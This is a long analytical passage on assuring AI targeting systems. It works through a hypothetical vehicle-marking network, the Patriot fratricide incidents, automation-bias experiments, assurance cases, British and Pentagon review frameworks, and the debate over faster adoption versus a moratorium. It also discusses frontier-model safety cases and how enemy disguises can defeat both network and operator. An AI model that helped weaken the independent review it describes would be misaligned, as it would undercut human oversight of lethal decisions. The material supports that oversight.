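Redundancy is more useful when the second sensor works differently from the first, since two networks trained on similar pictures share many errors. Suppose the display shows a mark only if a radar also classifies the vehicle as military. The radar agrees with 80% of the camera's correct marks and 10% of its wrong ones:

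| Marks on one pass over the town | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 19 | 20 | about half |
| Radar must agree | 15 | 2 | 12% |
| Radar must agree, but it also mistakes many pipes for launch tubes | 15 | 10 | 40% |

The second row shows a large improvement, although the operator loses four correct marks. In the third row, the radar confirms half of the wrong marks, which removes most of the benefit. Both sensors also classify a vehicle by its physical features, so neither can identify who is using an ordinary pick-up. A radar that traces a rocket back to its launch point gives better evidence, because firing a rocket is a hostile act whatever the vehicle looks like.

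### When stopping also costs lives

Run-time assurance needs a safe state for the backup to reach. Cars can usually stop, and aircraft can fly in circles at a safe height. The obvious equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, but holding fire can also cause deaths.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has caused deaths both by firing and by failing to fire. In February 1991 a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. GAO found in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that a timing error had grown over the roughly 100 hours the system had been running, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

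On a routine patrol, the vehicle marker can fall back on unmarked video. If a rocket launcher is about to fire on troops, the delay this causes may be fatal. The best fallback therefore depends on whether the vehicle is a launcher, which the monitor cannot determine.

A programme can at least choose the fallback for each situation in advance. On patrol, the unit could wait for a second analyst. Under fire, it could rely on the radar's launch point and the operator's own view. Aborting a weapon already in flight requires an empty place for it to come down, which somebody has to find before launch. The law of war also limits the choice, because an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are, and danger to troops does not remove that doubt.

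### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and fired in self-defence.

The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found several causes. The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew had limited information about the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly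 and trust the system, with little instruction on false alarms.

A person approved that launch but had almost no basis for challenging the computer. In a later accident, it is less clear that anyone meant to fire. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that, after the Tornado was lost, commanders told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, a battery's screen showed an incoming missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The standby order was meant to prevent unwanted launches, but it relied on everyone remembering what "ready" would do.

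*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than the war its crews were fighting. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have reported about 41 false missiles, more than four for every real one. The board recommended more oversight and control by operators. That would help when many friendly aircraft are flying, but it could be too slow against a large salvo.

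The second accident also shows why a label such as "human in the loop" gives little information about a weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that an attack drone may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes during a mission. An assessor therefore needs to know which mode the drone is in at each moment, and whether the operator knows it too.

### Experiments on automation bias

People often follow an automated aid when other evidence contradicts it, or miss problems that it fails to flag. Psychologists call this automation bias.

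In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. An operator checking a model's marks might similarly overlook a launcher the model failed to mark, or approve a wrong mark.

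Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong suggestions from a machine, but does not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists were using a medical rating scale, not making yes-or-no decisions about targets, so these percentages can't be applied directly to weapons operators. But they make it risky to assume that an operator will reject 99 of every 100 wrong marks. If operators rejected only half, they would approve about ten attacks on civilian vehicles on each pass over the town, instead of one every five passes.

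Two experiments came closer to that decision. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had 558 participants decide whether people in simulated drone images were enemies or civilians. After each decision, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds roughly 60% to 70% of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, but the experimenters had asked them to take the task seriously.

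The largest study suggests that this behaviour varies with knowledge of AI, but does not simply rise or fall with it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the aid was described. The participants were members of the public, so an armed force would have to test its own operators, but the result suggests that brief training may encourage over-reliance if it raises confidence more than understanding.

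### How long approval takes

There is little public evidence on how long human approval takes. The best-known figure comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), a +972 Magazine article based on accounts from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender suggested, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the records.

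An American officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he estimated he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. This was one person's estimate, not a measurement from combat. Central Command reportedly generated about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, an average of one every 86 seconds, but many people may have worked on them at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

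A fast approval is not necessarily careless, since an operator may need only a few seconds to recognise a tank in an open field, but harder cases need more time. In the new region, the vehicle marker produces 476 marks for every 10,000 vehicles. If one operator has two hours to check those marks, each gets about 15 seconds, which is not enough time to ask another analyst or watch who gets out of a truck.

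### When a person adds real protection

The Patriot inquiries and the experiments suggest several conditions for treating approval as a safety barrier:

- The operator has evidence that did not come from the network, such as a radar track, a wide view of the street or a second analyst's opinion formed without seeing the mark. Asking operators to decide before the mark appears may help, but Holbrook's participants also decided first and then gave way. A programme could require new evidence, beyond the mark itself, before an operator changes a rejection to an approval.
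- There is enough time to use that evidence. If marks arrive faster than operators can check them, the system should hold some back instead of shortening each check.
- Silence never counts as approval, and the operator knows exactly which command releases the weapon and which mode the system is in.
- Operators can reject a mark without being punished for slowing the mission. A commander who counts only approved targets will discourage rejections.
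- Operators regularly practise on wrong marks, including the kinds that the network makes most confidently.

A programme that meets all these conditions still has to measure how often operators approve wrong marks, by planting some in footage. To support the assumed rate of one missed error in 100, operators would have to review 300 planted marks without approving any. The programme should run the test under the workload and time pressure that operators will face in service, and report the results separately for each type of vehicle.

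## Assurance cases and independent review in defence

By the time a programme seeks approval for the vehicle marker, it may have a hazard log, error rates from stored images, a red-team report and a trial in which operators checked deliberately wrong marks. None of these alone shows that the aircraft is acceptably safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about a system in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The value of an assurance case depends on its reviewers, and armed forces mostly review their own cases.

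### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, paid for the work. The templates use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about a system or one of its parts, evidence is a set of facts, and the argument explains why the facts support the claim.

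A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to check, so engineers break it into sub-claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. Each step needs a "side claim" that justifies it. For example, if engineers divide a claim about an aircraft into claims about its parts, the side claim might be that the parts do not interact dangerously.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true.

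### A short case for the vehicle marker

With invented test results, the core of a case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In daylight and clear air over one named district, operators approve attacks on no more than one in 4,000 of the civilian vehicles filmed |
| Sub-claim 1 | The network wrongly marks no more than 2.5% of civilian vehicles |
| Evidence for 1 | 60 wrong marks in a test on 3,000 different civilian vehicles |
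| Sub-claim 2 | Operators approve no more than 1% of wrong marks |
| Evidence for 2 | No approvals in a trial with 300 planted wrong marks |
| Sub-claim 3 | The flight computer refuses to attack outside the district or after dark |
| Evidence for 3 | Reviews and tests of ordinary software |
| Argument | A wrong approval requires a wrong mark and an operator who misses it, and 2.5% × 1% is one in 4,000 |
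| Side claims | The test vehicles resemble those in the district, and the planted marks were as hard to reject as real ones |

Each of the two percentages is a 95% upper bound, so the programme can have at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. The case does not show that one wrong approval in 4,000 is tolerable, and somebody has to set that threshold separately.

Suppose a reviewer attaches a defeater saying that the 3,000 test vehicles came from a region where few pick-up trucks carry roof loads. This undercuts sub-claim 1. To answer it, the programme films 100 civilian vehicles in the district. If the network wrongly marks 17 of them, the programme has a rebutting defeater, and the claim is almost certainly false. If it wrongly marks two, the result rules out an error rate as high as 17%, but the upper bound is still about 6%. The programme must then weaken its top claim to about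 one in 1,600 or film many more vehicles. Even then, the labels on the 100 vehicles remain in doubt, because analysts assigned them from the air and nobody on the ground confirmed them.

A second defeater is that the enemy can fix dummy launch tubes to civilian lorries. This undercuts the argument itself, because the same disguise may fool both the network and the operator, so engineers can no longer multiply the two percentages. A red team could measure how often operators approve attacks on such lorries. If they do so 10% of the time, the enemy can use up the whole allowance of one in 4,000 by altering one civilian vehicle in 400. No test can show how many lorries the enemy will alter, so this defeater remains unanswered. The case should record this, because the official who signs it is accepting that risk.

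Nobody has a settled way to add up the doubts that remain in an assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence a research topic, and expect that in many situations engineers will work on each doubt, or defeater, until they judge it no longer significant.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Most of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without reading the reports.

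One protection is a counter-case, written to try to refute the claim. The Dstl project held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates. A programme would benefit most if the people writing the counter-case did not work for whoever wrote the original case.

### British and American frameworks

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, is binding policy for all British defence projects that include AI. It requires programmes to show that their use of AI is safe and follows the ministry's five ethical principles, which include reliability and human responsibility, but it does not set a single top claim.

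In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process based on assurance cases. Its authors come from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory.

| | Dstl-funded templates | JSP 936 | Pentagon-MITRE framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Guidance | Mandatory policy | Proposal |
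| Top claim | The system is adequately safe, made precise for each use | None in a fixed form | Within its defined scope, the system does its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life |
| Evidence | Requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, data, trials and control of changes | Ethical risk assessment, hazard and security analysis, independent verification data, tests at and beyond the edge of the operational design domain | Whatever the programme's assurance plan specifies |
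| Who signs | Left to existing regulation | Depends on the risk rating | Whoever the assurance plan names |

JSP 936 has the most demanding evidence requirements of these. Programmes must carry out a hazard analysis, and the policy recommends that it cover failures in the training data. Programmes must also keep a third set of data, apart from the training and test sets, for a separate team to use when verifying the model. The security analysis must consider inputs an adversary has designed to mislead the model. After retraining, developers must test old behaviour as well as new. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that AI is harder to assure than ordinary software, and programmes must not adopt AI where this difficulty creates too much risk.

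The ministry also sets who can approve a project, based on its ethical risk. The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a senior civil servant, decides on projects with a "critical" or "severe" risk, or in exceptional cases a minister does. Projects with a "major" risk go to a department-wide committee, and the military service or other organisation running the project can approve anything lower. Each of these organisations appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board sends the Under-Secretary a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check.

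The approval level depends on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, which gives programmes a way to avoid senior review. Suppose the vehicle marker's programme assumes that operators reject 99 of every 100 wrong marks. The remaining risk may then look moderate, and the service can approve its own aircraft. If operators reject only half, they will approve 50 times as many wrong attacks as the rating assumed. The ministry could prevent this by crediting each safeguard only with the reliability shown in tests.

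It is difficult to tell how well the policy works in practice. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point", because many supporting tools were still in development. UK Defence Journal reports that every major organisation in the ministry had appointed its senior officer by 2025. But the second part of the policy, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies an ethics tool made with Dstl. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the first part.

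The American framework has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. It is strongest on problems that departments miss when they review a system separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that tests a system's software without considering misleading inputs, while a safety board approves the machinery without realising that such inputs could make it move dangerously. Each review meets its own requirements, but nobody finds the fault. A single assurance case would use both reviews to support one claim, and could also spare developers from repeating similar tests for different offices.

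The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk or assign roles. It leaves system developers to establish the protocols and criteria for accepting the case, so a developer could influence how reviewers judge its own work. The top claim also combines performing the task with avoiding unacceptable risk. A programme should split it into two sub-claims, so that a high detection rate cannot compensate for wrongly marking civilian vehicles.

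### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Both the templates and the frameworks assume that someone can state what the system is for. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now write "safety cases" for models without a stated use, and offer general ability tests as evidence. A high score on puzzles does not show that a model can safely help select targets. They compare this practice with aviation, where a regulator approves a particular design against specific requirements and has no test for vehicles in general.

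They also think companies have changed the meaning of "safety case". A safety case should show that a system meets a threshold already set, and they criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to help set its targets. Other companies make claims about whether a model might cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or giving a number. The borrowed term could mislead officers responsible for managing risk into thinking a model meets military standards. They say the Pentagon itself took the capability-testing approach in Task Force Lima, which it set up to work out how to evaluate such models for defence.

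*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines a safety case, much as other industries do, as an argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) likewise starts by defining the setting in which a developer will deploy a model and the outcomes that would be unacceptable.

They can also argue that some claims do not need a list of uses. If a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack even when experts try hard to make it, it cannot carry one out for any customer. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out such an "inability" argument in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge one attempt to make general arguments easier to verify, but say it still lacks concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable.

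The reply is sound for the danger that a model might be too capable. In targeting, the more immediate danger is that it is not capable enough and describes a clinic as a weapons store. Evidence that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack has no bearing on that mistake. A general assurance case could still be useful as one piece of evidence, as an engine's certificate is to an aircraft maker, but the armed force would have to write the rest of the case for its own use of the model.

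### Who can reject the case

An airliner's manufacturer needs a certificate from a regulator that neither builds nor flies the aircraft. Medical regulators have similar power over high-risk devices, and the FDA also reviews plans for later changes to them. Outside regulators can still fail, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. But regulators can refuse approval, and they grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes.

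Under MIL-STD-882E, the official who accepts a weapon's risk belongs to the department that wants the weapon. This makes some sense, because that official also knows what may happen to troops who go without it. But the official may be under pressure to field the weapon on time, and people outside the department usually cannot see the evidence.

A defence ministry can keep evidence secret and still have it reviewed independently. After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying separately from the people who buy and operate the aircraft, and its staff can read classified evidence. The senior officers under JSP 936 are less independent, since they work for the organisations whose AI they oversee.

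The AI Now Institute argues that companies hide how they build their models and armed forces hide how they use them, so independent experts can examine neither. JSP 936 requires a record of the origin of all training and test data, including data from third parties. If a company will not disclose its training data, the programme cannot keep this record and has to rely on testing the model from the outside.

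A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. JSP 936 recommends considering access to data and algorithms at that stage. In the United States, GAO reports that officials at four agencies, including the Pentagon, said their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases. Such lessons could include useful contract terms on data rights and testing.

### Review inside the Pentagon

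Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon must undergo further testing if machine learning changes how it operates.

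The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The vehicle marker would probably be exempt from the review because it is semi-autonomous. The directive's general testing requirements would still apply.

The Pentagon also has an operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 to assess weapons under realistic conditions. It reports to both the Secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, saying that it did redundant and non-essential work. Some duplication is plausible because the armed services run their own tests, but the office exists to check their work, since the services also want the weapons.

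The January 2026 AI strategy goes further. Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, says that "speed wins" and lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. Its main provisions on review are:

- The target of adopting suppliers' latest models within 30 days of release is a "primary procurement criterion".
- The board that can waive non-statutory requirements, called the Barrier Removal Board, meets monthly.
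- Officials are to treat trade-offs over risk "as if we were at war".
- AI contracts must allow "any lawful use", and models must be free of company policies that would limit lawful military applications.

The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission. The memo does not mention error rates or civilian harm. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the department would now treat barriers in areas such as testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

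The 30-day target is for commercial models, so it would not apply to the vehicle marker's network. But one of the strategy's seven priority projects will develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the steps leading to an attack. A new commercial model could therefore be used in targeting within a month of its release.

Thirty days is short but may be enough if the tests are ready in advance. Suppose a programme wants to know how often staff accept a model's errors, and plants ten errors a day among the ordinary outputs each team reviews. Testing staff on 300 errors would take one team 30 days, or three teams ten days. The programme would also need a bank of test cases with known correct answers.

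The Pentagon has recognised this need. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, sought proposals for an evaluation "harness" that can test models from any supplier. According to Peck, a defence journalist, the system must use benchmarks for specific missions, simulate failing networks and attack the models automatically. It must also compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. This answers part of Khlaaf and Myers West's objection, because the tests would start from a stated mission. However, the call for proposals does not yet provide a working system, and it came after the 30-day target.

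Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department has generally acted in that order. In May it increased the number of companies cleared to supply leading models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its capacity to evaluate the models to the same degree. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance as one of four priorities but assigned no office or money to it. The strategy's priority projects also missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, so removing barriers had not yet produced visible results.

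GAO's October report shows that few people are available to do the work. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts and was unlikely to recruit more staff during a reorganisation. A council that coordinates work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times, and still has no charter. KJZZ reports that four of the ten project officials surveyed said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The department accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October. It has also not finished responding to GAO's earlier call to identify the AI workforce.

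The chain of command is also a problem, because the official who must remove obstacles quickly supervises the people who might raise them. GAO notes that in August 2025 the department moved its AI office, which oversees responsible use, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The January strategy made the same Under Secretary responsible for the Barrier Removal Board.

### The case for speed

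Review can also contribute to deaths by delaying a system, for example if a rocket launcher kills soldiers because the only tool that could have found it was awaiting approval. An enemy can also adapt within weeks, as Russian forces did to the Excalibur shell, so even good evidence from a year of testing may be out of date. On this view, the ability to update a system quickly is a safety measure.

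Old models make errors too. If a unit uses a model to describe 1,000 sites a month and 4% of the descriptions are wrong, waiting six months for a model with a 2% error rate means 120 extra errors. Field use may also reveal faults that laboratory testers would not think to look for, which is why the Department of War wants feedback "within days not years". Even critics accept part of this argument. Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to clear away non-statutory barriers, and Kapusta and colleagues complain of repeated testing and disconnected approvals.

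The X-62A flights show that rapid development and safety can be compatible. Engineers were able to change the AI quickly because an independent system and a pilot could take over. This supports making rapid changes where such a backup exists, but a targeting model has no recovery action equivalent to levelling an aircraft's wings.

Supporters of faster adoption would need to show that it reduces total harm. They could compare wrong strikes and friendly casualties with and without a system, using the number of strikes as well as the error rate. They could also record every test the board waives and later check whether it would have caught a fault. The example of the 120 errors assumes that somebody has measured the new model's 2% on the unit's own sites, the kind of test a hurried programme may skip. Finally, supporters would need evidence that a rival gains a lasting advantage by fielding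 a model a few months earlier. The strategy asserts that there is a race but does not provide that evidence.

### The case for a moratorium

The AI Now Institute bases its argument on the burden of proof. It argues that there is no evidence that military AI systems comply with basic safety engineering or human rights law, and that this lack of evidence supports a moratorium until rigorous evaluation can provide sufficient assurance. Regulators used similar reasoning when they grounded the 737 MAX without first estimating how many more aircraft would crash.

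The argument is in some respects stronger for weapons than for airliners. The people in the filmed town have not agreed to the risk and cannot sue. Outsiders may never learn of a failure because of secrecy, so mistakes that would ground an airliner can continue. Every copy of a model may have the same flaw, and commercial models give an enemy new ways to interfere. If armed forces reorganise their staff around AI before anyone has tested it properly, they may find it very hard to stop using it.

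The effects of a failure could also spread beyond its immediate victims. *Time to Act* (2023), by the Washington research organisation CNAS, cites an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022, in what India called an accident, and raised fears of retaliation. The paper warns that poorly tested AI could make such incidents more common, and recommends working with adversaries as well as allies on testing. Such cooperation might also weaken the argument that caution gives a rival an advantage.

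Ending a moratorium would require an assurance case for each use, with a publicly agreed threshold and access to the model and its data for independent reviewers. The evidence would have to include tests against deliberate attempts to defeat the system. Some defeaters, such as uncertainty about how many lorries an enemy will disguise, may never be fully resolved. Supporters of a moratorium should therefore say how much remaining doubt they would accept, because otherwise it could become a permanent ban by default.

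Supporters of a moratorium also need evidence that it would be safer, since it would do harm if a tested network would have prevented more wrong strikes than it caused. They would have to estimate what happens if rivals do not join, and explain how to verify that rivals had joined.

The institute's wording covers "military uses of AI", which could include software that schedules truck repairs. A moratorium on using AI to select targets would be easier to defend. It could still allow the vehicle-marking network to run on flights over the town while operators work from plain video. Analysts could later compare the network's marks with the operators' decisions and with whatever investigators learn on the ground.
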